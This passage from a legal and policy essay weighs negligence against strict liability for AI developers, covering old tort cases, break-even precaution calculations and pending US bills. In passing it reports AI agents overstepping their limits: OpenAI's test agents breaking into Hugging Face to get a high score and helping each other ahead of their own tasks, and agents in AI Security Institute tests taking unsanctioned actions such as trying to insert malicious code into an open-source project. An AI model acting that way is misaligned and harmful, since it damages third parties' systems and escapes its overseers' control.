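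But precautions can be irreversible too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and in their view rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict openly published models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps where researchers may work. The next powerful technology would raise the same demands, so these emergency powers would become permanent.

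Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. When computer worms began spreading, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and although anyone can download them, they have mostly helped defenders. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) also wants resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

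Resilience is especially useful against uncontemplated harm because it does not depend on predicting the cause. A hospital with an offline copy of its patient records can recover them whether an AI agent, a criminal or a flood destroyed the originals. But a backup would not help after a catastrophe that left nobody able to restore it.

Narayanan and Kapoor see it as an advantage of resilience that it puts no costs on AI companies. In Shavell's analysis this is a drawback, because a company will run too many agents if others pay for protection against them. Hospitals should keep backups, but that leaves open who should pay when an agent gets through their defences.

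Their objection to extraordinary intervention also applies much better to some laws than to others. They give three signs of such intervention: it restricts activity because of harms that have not happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill clearly shows the first sign. A statute that makes a developer pay for the damage its own agents do shows none of them, though it would come closer to the second if it also made the developer pay for what criminals did with its models. In their original essay, they say that liability suits AI better than rules written in advance, but they warn that causation may be hard to prove and that lawsuits may discourage innovation.

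### What courts can do with old doctrine

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021) argue in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* that responsible innovation depends on confidence in the legal environment. The usual answer is that developers already know the basic rule and judges have applied it to new machines for two centuries.

In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), Guille landed his balloon in Swan's vegetable garden and called for help. A crowd broke through the fences and did far more damage than the balloon had. Guille argued that he should not have to pay for what the crowd did, but a New York court held him liable for all the damage. He could not steer the balloon to control where it landed, and anybody could have predicted that a balloon in trouble would attract a crowd. The court reached this result without legislation specific to balloons. A developer that releases an AI agent it cannot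 fully control is in a rather similar position.

Courts could apply strict liability to frontier AI without waiting for a legislature. American strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities owes a good deal to the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In 1860, water from a reservoir burst through disused mine shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The mill owners who had ordered the reservoir were not careless themselves, since they had left the work to an engineer and contractors, but in 1868 the House of Lords made them pay. It held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land for an unusual purpose is answerable if it escapes. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and a court could accept that comparison. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is also skeptical of the constant calls to "future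 proof" the law.

These cases show that courts can apply old doctrine to new machines, but that doing so can take a long time. Fletcher waited more than seven years for the final judgment. American courts then disagreed about whether to follow it. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), New York's highest court refused to hold a paper company strictly liable when its steam boiler exploded and flew onto a neighbour's land. For years afterwards, a factory owner's liability for such an accident could depend on which state the factory was in. An AI developer that has to guess what courts will decide may take too little care or too much. The economist John Calfee and the law professor Richard Craswell showed in 1984 that uncertain legal standards can have both effects.

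Courts also need somebody to sue, and Hugging Face did not.

A legislature that waits can sometimes apply its new law retroactively. Congress did so in 1980 with the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up toxic waste they had dumped years earlier. Retroactive liability may compensate victims, but it does little to deter harm, because it can affect what companies did earlier only if they expected such a law.

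Space law provides an example of liability rules adopted before an accident. In a 1972 convention, governments agreed that a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. Six years later, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. The negotiators did not need to predict which satellite would fall or why, because the rule made the launching state liable. They did know that satellites fall, though, so this kind of harm was not wholly unimagined.

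### Rules that wait for a capability

Astronomers have already agreed on how much evidence should trigger a warning. They issue an international warning whenever an asteroid more than about ten metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 the asteroid YR4 passed that threshold, and they issued the warning. Later measurements ruled out a collision in 2032, and the false alarm did very little harm.

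Narayanan and Kapoor use the same asteroid to explain what they mean by a "speculative" risk. YR4 would either hit Earth or miss, and further measurement could settle which. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category because the true risk may be zero, and they want governments to fund research to reduce the uncertainty. But we also need to decide in advance what to do with the results, and the asteroid rule worked because astronomers had done this as well as the research.

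Several American bills include a trigger for restricting AI development. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that the bill was still in committee after the November elections.

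No tool for measuring AI capabilities is as good as a telescope. Test scores depend on the software around a model, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, and developers may discover a capability only after release. Computing power is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2022, so the pause would apply to new models from the day it became law.

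Defining superintelligence in words causes other problems. According to the Los Angeles Times, the bill's first test is whether a system exceeds human cognitive ability. A chess program would qualify if one field is enough, but if a system must beat the best people at everything, it could do enormous damage before it met the definition. The second test, whether a system could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test for that ability.

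An imprecise trigger is tolerable if applying the rule by mistake has minor consequences. Many false alarms are acceptable when a rule only makes a developer report incidents or keep better records, but not when it stops development. Legislators can also provide ways to correct mistakes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer may contest this and the Commission may change the threshold.

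Liability doesn't require a capability test, because nobody pays until someone is hurt. This is an advantage for harms that no one has imagined, since no one could have written a test for the capability that causes them.

### What early rules get wrong

In 1865 Parliament required every self-propelled vehicle on British roads to have a person walking 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The rule was a response to heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required the walker, and it did not exempt light motor cars from the restrictions until 1896.

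Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in laws that lock in today's categories. A statute might label all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk", although some make life-changing decisions and others only turn scanned letters into text. It might make the developer of a general model responsible for every customer's use, including many the developer cannot know about. Or it might distinguish only between decisions with and without a human in the loop, which would discourage better forms of supervision that fall between the two.

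The American government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s, described in a 2026 essay, are another warning against regulating early. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption, so they restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing software that used it. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and commerce. The harm that officials feared was real, but keeping the restrictions would have suppressed uses whose value far outweighed it.

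Liability can also deter useful work. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that American software developers have mostly escaped tort suits, because most of tort law deals with physical harm, and warns that changing this could end the industry's dynamism. Part of this worry is economically sound. Suppose an AI product would bring society benefits worth 100 and cause harm worth 40, but its developer can collect only 30 from customers. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it will abandon the product, although society would have gained 60. But exempting developers from liability subsidises harmful products along with useful ones.

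An early law may reduce what victims can claim. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws. If the final text also displaced ordinary state tort claims, courts could no longer use those claims to adapt the law gradually, as opponents of early legislation rely on them to do.

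Another objection is that worry about superintelligence takes attention from harm AI is doing now. The two do compete for attention, since in September the House had one week to act before its election break. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and job losses matter far more than catastrophe. According to a review of their essay in the law journal Jotwell, their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Kolt thinks policymakers have a duty to address both present and future harms. A liability rule can do that fairly easily, because clearer rules on causation would help a future hospital and also the mother suing Character Technologies today, whom a ban on superintelligence would not help.

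Some people also suspect that developers talk about superintelligence out of self-interest, because it makes their products sound powerful and could lead to complicated rules that rich companies can follow more easily than small rivals. When President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, he asked when industry leaders had ever wanted rules that would bankrupt them if strongly applied. A cynic might answer that they expect weak rules. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required precautions against catastrophe and let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. A developer may exaggerate its warnings and still be right about the danger. The suspicion is more useful for deciding what kind of law to pass than whether to pass one, since licences with high fixed costs protect large companies, while damages are paid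 by whoever caused the harm.

### When acting now pays

Suppose acting now costs 10 units and would cut by a fifth a loss of 1,000 units that occurs with probability p. Acting saves 200 units if the loss would have occurred, so its expected benefit is 200p. It pays when 200p is more than 10, which means when p exceeds 5%. In general, if c is the cost, e the fraction by which the rule cuts the loss, and L the loss, acting pays when

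p > c / (e × L)

| Change | Cost | Cut in the loss | Loss | Acting pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1/5 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Larger loss | 10 | 1/5 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| More effective rule | 10 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Less effective rule | 10 | 1/50 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Cheaper rule | 2 | 1/5 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Dearer rule | 100 | 1/5 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Very costly rule | 250 | 1/5 | 1,000 | Never |

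People who want early action tend to emphasise L, the size of the catastrophe. But e, the fraction of the loss a rule would prevent, matters just as much and is at least as hard to estimate. If the loss is a million units, a rule that cuts it by a fifth is worth adopting even when p is tiny, but a rule that cuts it by only one part in 100,000 is not worth adopting at any probability. A rule that drove AI development towards less careful companies could even increase the loss.

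The calculation so far ignores the possibility of acting later. Suppose a legislature waits for a clear warning, and if the loss is coming, there is a probability w that the warning arrives early enough for the same rule to work just as well. Acting at once costs 10 + 800p on average. Waiting costs 810p if the warning always comes in time and 1,000p if it never does. Acting at once is then better only when

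p > 10 / (200 − 190w)

The threshold is still 5% if no warning will come, but it rises to 9.5% if w is 50% and to about 34% if w is 90%. Much of the disagreement about early legislation is therefore about w. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems to emerge gradually and visibly, while forecasters who expect AI to accelerate its own development fear that the loss may soon follow the warning.

A legislature can also raise w by preparing. Suppose that spending 1 unit on setting up incident reporting, testing that shutdown works and drafting a rule in advance raises w from 50% to 90%. With these invented numbers, preparing is better than simply waiting when p is above 1.3%, and better than acting at once when p is below about 31%. This example puts numbers on Sunstein's option. Preparation works less well against harms nobody has imagined, because nobody knows which warning to look for, but a specific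 rule would also be less effective against them.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

People disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates like Amodei's are too poorly grounded to use in a cost-benefit calculation, and note that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

One way to decide without p is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 810 if the legislature acts and 1,000 if it does not, so maximin favours acting. But it would favour any rule costing less than 200, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, Sunstein finds maximin tempting when probabilities are unknown, but sees serious problems if avoiding the worst case is very costly,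 gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. All of these could apply to a ban on advanced AI, which might delay medical discoveries or push development into secrecy.

Another method, minimax regret, picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. If the legislature acts and no catastrophe was coming, it has wasted 10 units. If it waits and the catastrophe comes, it loses 190 units more than it would have by acting. Minimax regret therefore favours acting. If acting cost 150 units instead of 10, minimax regret would favour waiting, whereas maximin would still favour acting. Neither method uses p, the probability of catastrophe, so each gives the same answer whether the catastrophe is remote or likely.

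The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, comes in stronger and weaker forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the 1998 Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, with the 1992 Rio Declaration. Rio says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because it covers only cost-effective measures, applying it still requires weighing costs against benefits. No AI developer could satisfy a strict reading of Wingspread, since nobody can prove that a large neural network is harmless. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers the weaker versions sensible but thinks the strong ones give no guidance, because regulation carries risks too and would fail the same test.

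Sunstein later defended a more specific principle for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) bases it partly on unknown probabilities and partly on two human failings. People underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes, and politicians delay when a precaution's burdens come now and its benefits much later. If he is right about politicians, the usual political process will tend to produce too little precaution even when everyone involved is sensible. The House Speaker's remark in September that AI legislation can't be rushed could reflect either this tendency to delay or justified caution.

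Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of law and economics, suggested a way to make such choices without first agreeing on p. In *Catastrophe* (2004), which covers dangers from asteroids to runaway AI, he divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. The result is roughly the probability that the government is implicitly assuming. The break-even formula also accounts for how well the spending works. In the original example, a legislature that refuses to spend 10 units is acting as if p were below 5%.

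People who disagree about p can still agree on a law if their estimates fall on the same side of its break-even figure. Someone who puts p at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support a law whose benefits exceed its costs when p is above 1%, but they will disagree about one that breaks even at 5%. The House draft to ease lawsuits could win over both of them if it costs as little as its supporters hope. A pause on all advanced development would need either a much higher p or much better evidence that it works. Nobody has yet measured the costs of either proposal with any confidence.

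## Negligence or strict liability when the risks are unknown

Legislators who want to make it easier to sue AI developers have to decide whether a victim must prove negligence or, under strict liability, only that the AI caused the harm.

When everyone knows the risks, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions, as they did in the quarry example, but only strict liability limits how often the quarry blasts. For an AI company, running more agents is the equivalent of blasting more often. A court can judge whether a test environment was secure, but it would rarely ask whether OpenAI needed tens of thousands of agents in it. Under strict liability, OpenAI has a reason to ask that itself, because each extra agent adds to the damages it can expect to pay.

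All of this assumes that the company and the court know how likely the harm is. Economists have dropped that assumption in several ways, and they disagree about which rule then works better.

### How a lawsuit spreads knowledge of a danger

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum argue in *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (2024) that negligence has an advantage when a danger is new, because a court that sets a standard of care also tells everyone else how serious the danger is. In a 2019 draft, Chakravarty and colleagues begin by asking why, if both rules produce the same care, courts in England and America ordinarily use negligence, which costs more to run than strict liability.

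Their answer requires a way to describe how people revise beliefs when they discover something they had never considered. Suppose an AI company uses agents to test security and to collect public statistics. It thinks the testing has a 20% chance each year of damaging a stranger's computers and that collecting statistics cannot hurt anybody. Then an agent collecting statistics damages a stranger's computers. The stranger sues, and everyone learns from the case that collecting statistics has a 10% chance of causing such damage each year.

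| What happens in a year | Belief before the lawsuit | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 80% | 72% |
| Damage from security testing only | 20% | 18% |
| Damage from collecting statistics only | 0% | 8% |
| Damage from both | 0% | 2% |

In ordinary Bayesian updating, people rule out some possibilities and raise the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, people discover new possibilities and lower the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. A year without damage, now at 72%, is therefore still four times as likely as a year in which only security testing causes damage, now at 18%.

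The rule does not determine how to divide the new 10% between the last two rows. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the two jobs cause damage independently, which gives 8% and 2% and leaves the total risk from security testing at 20%. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because both jobs may use the same model, and a flaw in one job may well affect the other. Without the independence assumption, the court in their model can only give a range for the care that security testing needs.

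Next comes the choice of care. In the simplest version of the model, care x runs from 0 to 1, costs x², and removes the fraction x of the expected harm. If the harm is h and its probability is δ, the total cost is

x² + δh(1 − x)

which is lowest when x = δh/2. With a harm of 10 units and a probability of 10%, the best level of care is 0.5.

Under negligence, the court announces that reasonable care is 0.5. Another company that knows the harm is 10 can calculate that its probability is 2 × 0.5 / 10, or 10%. It can then choose the right care for its own circumstances, even if its costs differ from the defendant's. Under strict liability, the court only orders the defendant to pay 10. Other companies learn that the harm is possible but not how likely it is, so each has to spend money finding out.

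Real courts reveal much less than this. A jury usually decides only whether the defendant was careless, and nobody can calculate a probability from that. If a jury found OpenAI negligent for not running its monitoring software, other developers would learn that they should run theirs, which is useful, but they wouldn't learn how large the risk is.

The examples that Chakravarty and colleagues use do not isolate the effect either. Dow stopped making the toxic ingredient of Agent Orange seven months before it and the other manufacturers settled with Vietnam veterans. The National Football League adopted a concussion protocol seven months before it settled with retired players. Neither was responding to a standard of care set by a final judgment. The lawsuits seem to have drawn attention to the dangers, and lawsuits under strict liability would do that too.

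The model also concerns what happens after the first victim has sued. Before that, people in it do not know about the danger or suspect that they are missing anything. AI developers do suspect it, since Anthropic has warned investors about capabilities it may discover only after an incident. Suppose a company expects surprises of unknown kinds to cost strangers $40 million a year, and slower releases and closer monitoring would halve that for $10 million. Under strict liability, the company saves $20 million by spending $10 million. Under negligence, it saves nothing unless a court would count those measures as part of reasonable care. This is a considerable advantage of strict liability when a company knows surprises happen, and it applies before anyone has been hurt.

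Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that negligence is more robust to unawareness than strict liability, but do not claim that it is better overall. They hold the amount of activity fixed, assume that defendants can pay, and leave out regulators, who could also publicise a new danger. An AI developer could publicise one too, without being found at fault, as OpenAI did when it let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack.

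### When the company and the public disagree

Even after people know that a harm is possible, they may disagree about its probability. In earlier work that Chakravarty and colleagues summarise, the economist Luigi Franzoni found that strict liability does better when the injurer is less averse to uncertainty than the victim and can estimate the risk more precisely. A developer with years of test results can often make the more precise estimate. But Franzoni found that negligence does better when the harm is spread over very many victims, as it might be if an AI agent disrupted a payment system for an afternoon.

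Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, allows the company and the victims to hold different beliefs about the risk. Under strict liability, the company chooses its level of care based on its own estimate of the risk. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing and the victims bear the loss, so Franzoni argues that the court should base the standard of care on the victims' beliefs. If the victims disagree, he would use the average of their beliefs.

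Suppose the possible harm is $100 million and a precaution costs $1 million. A confident company thinks the precaution would cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1.5%, while the public thinks it would cut it from 20% to 10%. Under strict liability, the company skips the precaution because it expects to pay $2 million in damages without it and $2.5 million in total with it. Under negligence, the court requires the precaution because, by the public's estimate, spending $1 million prevents $10 million in expected harm. The company complies because the precaution costs less than the $2 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages.

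The table compares this case with the opposite one, in which the company and the public swap beliefs. Each cost is the sum of what the two sides expect to bear, by their own estimates.

| Who expects more harm | Strict liability, with damages of $100 million | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The public | No precaution; cost $2 million | Precaution; cost $11 million |
| The company | Precaution; cost $11 million | No precaution; cost $2 million |

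By this measure, the better rule puts the loss on whichever side thinks it less likely, which means strict liability when the public is more worried and negligence when the company is. Surprisingly, the better rule in each row leads to less care. For the first row, Franzoni proposes raising damages above the harm. If the company had to pay $300 million, it would expect to lose $6 million without the precaution and $5.5 million with it, so it would take the precaution. The worried public would also value the promise of a larger payment. But if damages were set too high, the company would spend too much on care.

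Part of this gain is like the gain from a bet between two people who can't both be right, so Franzoni also asks whether a change of rule could still benefit both sides if they shared some belief. If a switch from strict liability to negligence passes his main test, it always passes this one too, but raising damages above the harm can fail it.

Franzoni mentions self-driving cars as an example of a technology with disputed risks, but applying his model to frontier developers goes beyond his paper. Some of these developers fear their own systems, but the model makes sense for those that do not. A company that is sure its agents are harmless should not mind promising to pay for any harm they do, and if the promise alone doesn't make it careful, higher damages may.

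Franzoni's model seems to give the wrong answer when a developer fears its systems more than the public does. It would replace strict liability with negligence and base the standard of care on the beliefs of people who have not seen the test results. Franzoni assumes that both beliefs fit the available evidence and that nobody can manipulate them, but frontier developers hold much of the evidence privately and influence public beliefs through their advertising and warnings. When a company is more worried because it knows more, the law should make it act on that knowledge, as strict liability does.

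Franzoni's case for switching to negligence also relies on the company paying the victims in advance to accept the risk. A customer might get that payment as a lower price, but a hospital with no connection to the company gets nothing.

The public is probably more worried than many developers are. A 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is weak evidence because the question did not ask for probabilities, but it points towards strict liability in Franzoni's model. A drawback of strict liability is that if each developer acts on its own beliefs, the least worried one will take the fewest precautions, and its agents can reach the same hospitals as everyone else's. A common standard of care would apply to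 all developers.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting. Many of them use six factors from section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published in 1977:

- how high the risk of harm to people, land or goods is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
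- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh these six factors together, and a plaintiff can win without proving all of them. An article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary, instead treats them as elements that must each be proved, and finds that frontier AI satisfies all six. The place factor is hard to apply to the internet, and people will disagree for years about the value of AI to the community. The case is more likely to depend on the factors of reasonable care and common usage.

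In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro supports the classification on the ground that safeguards for AI are bound to be imperfect. "Ultrahazardous" is an older name for the same doctrine. Mondaq cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that support his argument. In 122 sessions, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a faulty barrier does not explain these actions.

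The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of a risk that care cannot remove, because OpenAI had monitoring software that might have caught the agents in time but didn't run it. In 1990 Judge Posner rejected strict liability for a company that shipped a toxic chemical through the Chicago suburbs, because the leak had resulted from carelessness, which negligence law could deal with. He thought strict liability was useful mainly where the remedy is to do less of something or do it elsewhere. A developer could cite him to argue against strict liability for the Hugging Face attack, but a plaintiff could reply that the remedy might well have been to run fewer agents.

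The hardest objection to calling AI development abnormally dangerous is that AI is in common usage. Driving kills many people, but courts do not call it abnormally dangerous, because nearly everyone does it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, but that may not defeat the objection. The Institute's 2010 restatement explains that supplying gas or electricity can be in common usage even if a single company does it, because the pipes and wires are everywhere. As with foreseeability, much depends on how the activity is described. Using AI is common, but it is uncommon to test how well an unreleased model, with its safeguards reduced, can attack software.

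Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the law should treat frontier developers somewhat like keepers of wild animals, who are strictly liable for the harm their animals cause even if they have trained them. In the English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was about as tame as a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. Similarly, a developer could have to pay for harm caused by a model's bad behavior even if it had trained the model to behave well.

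Owners of dogs and other domestic animals traditionally faced strict liability only if they knew the particular animal was dangerous. Even a court that compared AI to a dog might now hold a developer strictly liable, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems. The analogy to animals is imperfect because each new model is in some respects a new species, whereas people have known for thousands of years how elephants and tigers behave.

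Porcaro points out that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, so AI harms such as stolen data or lost business may not count. The 2010 restatement refers only to physical harm.

The other limit on strict liability is the kind of harm it covers. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), vibrations from blasting in Washington State frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The state's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because frightened mink were not among the dangers that made blasting abnormally dangerous. A court that followed this reasoning would hold a developer strictly liable for an intrusion, since intrusions are the reason to call the activity dangerous, but might not do so for a kind of harm nobody had ever connected with AI. Existing doctrine is therefore weakest for the wholly new harms that worry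 Kovač.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would need to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's admission in July, thought Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards. He was not sure this had been unreasonable, since testing a less restricted model has benefits. The reports published in August gave Hugging Face better arguments by showing that OpenAI had missed warning signs and left its monitoring software off. Plaintiffs win negligence cases by pointing to easy precautions like turning on software the defendant already had.

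Hugging Face would still have trouble recovering its losses, because courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss between strangers. California's Supreme Court did so in 2019, when businesses near a huge gas leak sued for lost income. Hugging Face could answer that the agents had interfered with its servers, which are property, but a customer that lost sales while those servers were down would have a weaker claim.

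Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI took too few precautions. It would have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and OpenAI has admitted that they caused the intrusion. Hugging Face would also have to persuade the court that tests of this kind are abnormally dangerous activities. If it succeeded, it would probably be the first plaintiff to win that argument about AI.

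Vicarious liability is another route. It makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well in an internal exercise, the company would be liable. Weil explains that this rule does not reach an AI agent, because the agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach, so there is no wrong for which the company could answer.

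Weil considers what would happen if the law did place duties on AI systems. He distinguishes misconduct in pursuit of a task the company assigned from misconduct in pursuit of a goal the model acquired in training against its developer's wishes. Similarly, a nightclub is liable when its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a high score, the goal OpenAI had set, so OpenAI would be liable on this view.

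The distinction is hard to apply to the full record. Nobody had assigned the agents to help each other, a habit that OpenAI thinks they carried over from training, yet some put it ahead of their own tasks. It is unclear whether those agents acted for OpenAI's purposes or their own. The distinction would also perversely let a developer escape vicarious liability in the cases where its training had failed most badly. Weil treats this as what ordinary doctrine would imply, but he prefers strict liability.

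Courts could reduce the problem by taking a broader view of what counts as part of the job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock and flooded part of it. He wasn't serving the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by sailors returning drunk is a characteristic risk of running a ship. Unwanted goals are similarly a characteristic risk of training AI.

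Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law give AI agents duties without giving them rights, and that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders. Vicarious liability requires a wrongful act by the agent, which an AI cannot currently commit because it has no legal duties. If it had them, a court could ask whether a person would have been allowed to do what the agent did, without having to establish what the engineers knew. But since an agent has no money of its own, such duties will deter harm only if they change how companies design agents or how much those companies have to pay.

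### Bills that would change the rule

Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have proposed laws close to this idea, though these would place no duty on the AI itself. According to What's Up Newp (2025), the Rhode Island sponsors wanted to cover accidents in which a system does something harmful that its user did not intend. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if an adult human who did what the AI did would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime, and if neither the user nor a company that modified the system intended the conduct or carelessly caused it. The bill excludes defamation. If a person behaving that way would have had the relevant intention, the court would presume that the AI had it too, and the developer could not object that machines have no mental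 states.

The bill would work well in the hospital case. A person who deliberately broke into the computers would have committed a crime, so the developer would pay even if the method was unknown. But the developer would owe nothing for a wholly unimagined harm that involved no intrusion or other deliberate wrong, because a human is not negligent for failing to foresee what no reasonable human could foresee.

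The human standard also becomes too low as AI becomes superhuman. A system that can detect a danger no person would notice could ignore it and still meet the standard of care for humans. Under the 2026 bill, meeting that standard is an "absolute defense", which covers claims under existing law as well. The previous version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), made it a defence to strict liability only. Although the bill is meant to help victims, the new wording could leave some of them worse off by protecting a developer that trained its system carelessly, as long as the system itself acted no worse than a reasonable person would.

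New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025) applies only to the largest models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations in training and a cost above $100 million. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes it as strict liability for injuries to people who were not using the model. By contrast, New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, and "provider" could include a shop with a customer-service bot on its website. Neither Hugging Face nor the hospital could use that provision, since neither was a user.

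The main federal bills rely more on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking that it knew, or had reason to know, its agent could do. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists strict liability among the Act's grounds for suing, but a claim for defective design would require proof that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence.

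| Bill | When the developer pays | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | A human who acted as the AI did would be liable, and no user or intermediary was at fault | House Judiciary Committee, February 2026 |
| New York A8833 | A very large model injures a non-user | Assembly committee, January 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | A chatbot injures its user | Assembly Appropriations Committee, October 2026 |
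| AI LEAD Act | The AI is a defective or unreasonably dangerous product, lacks warnings or breaks an express warranty | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking it had reason to expect | Announced in the Senate, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Details still in draft; would make suits by third parties easier | House draft, October 2026 |

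None of these seems to have become law by December 2026. Rhode Island's legislature passed laws on particular uses of AI but hesitated over broader ones (Providence Business News, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did*, 2026). New York's lawmakers also turned from regulating developers to regulating uses before adjourning in June (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, 2026). The hacking bill was still pending on 9 November (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is the sponsor of the CLAIM Act draft (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

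Other proposals would limit liability or the states' power to impose it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. It has not passed, and it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which involved no professional client. Some state bills offer a safe harbour to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Hendrix describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but keep laws of general application. The draft should leave ordinary negligence claims intact, but it might block a state statute that imposed strict liability on AI developers alone.

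### Would strict liability slow innovation?

Many Republicans in Congress stress that the United States must compete with China in AI, and President Trump argues that new restrictions would hold back American technology. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, replied at a September hearing that developers would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their agents if they expected to pay for what the agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Both claims are plausible, but neither side offered measurements to support its claim.

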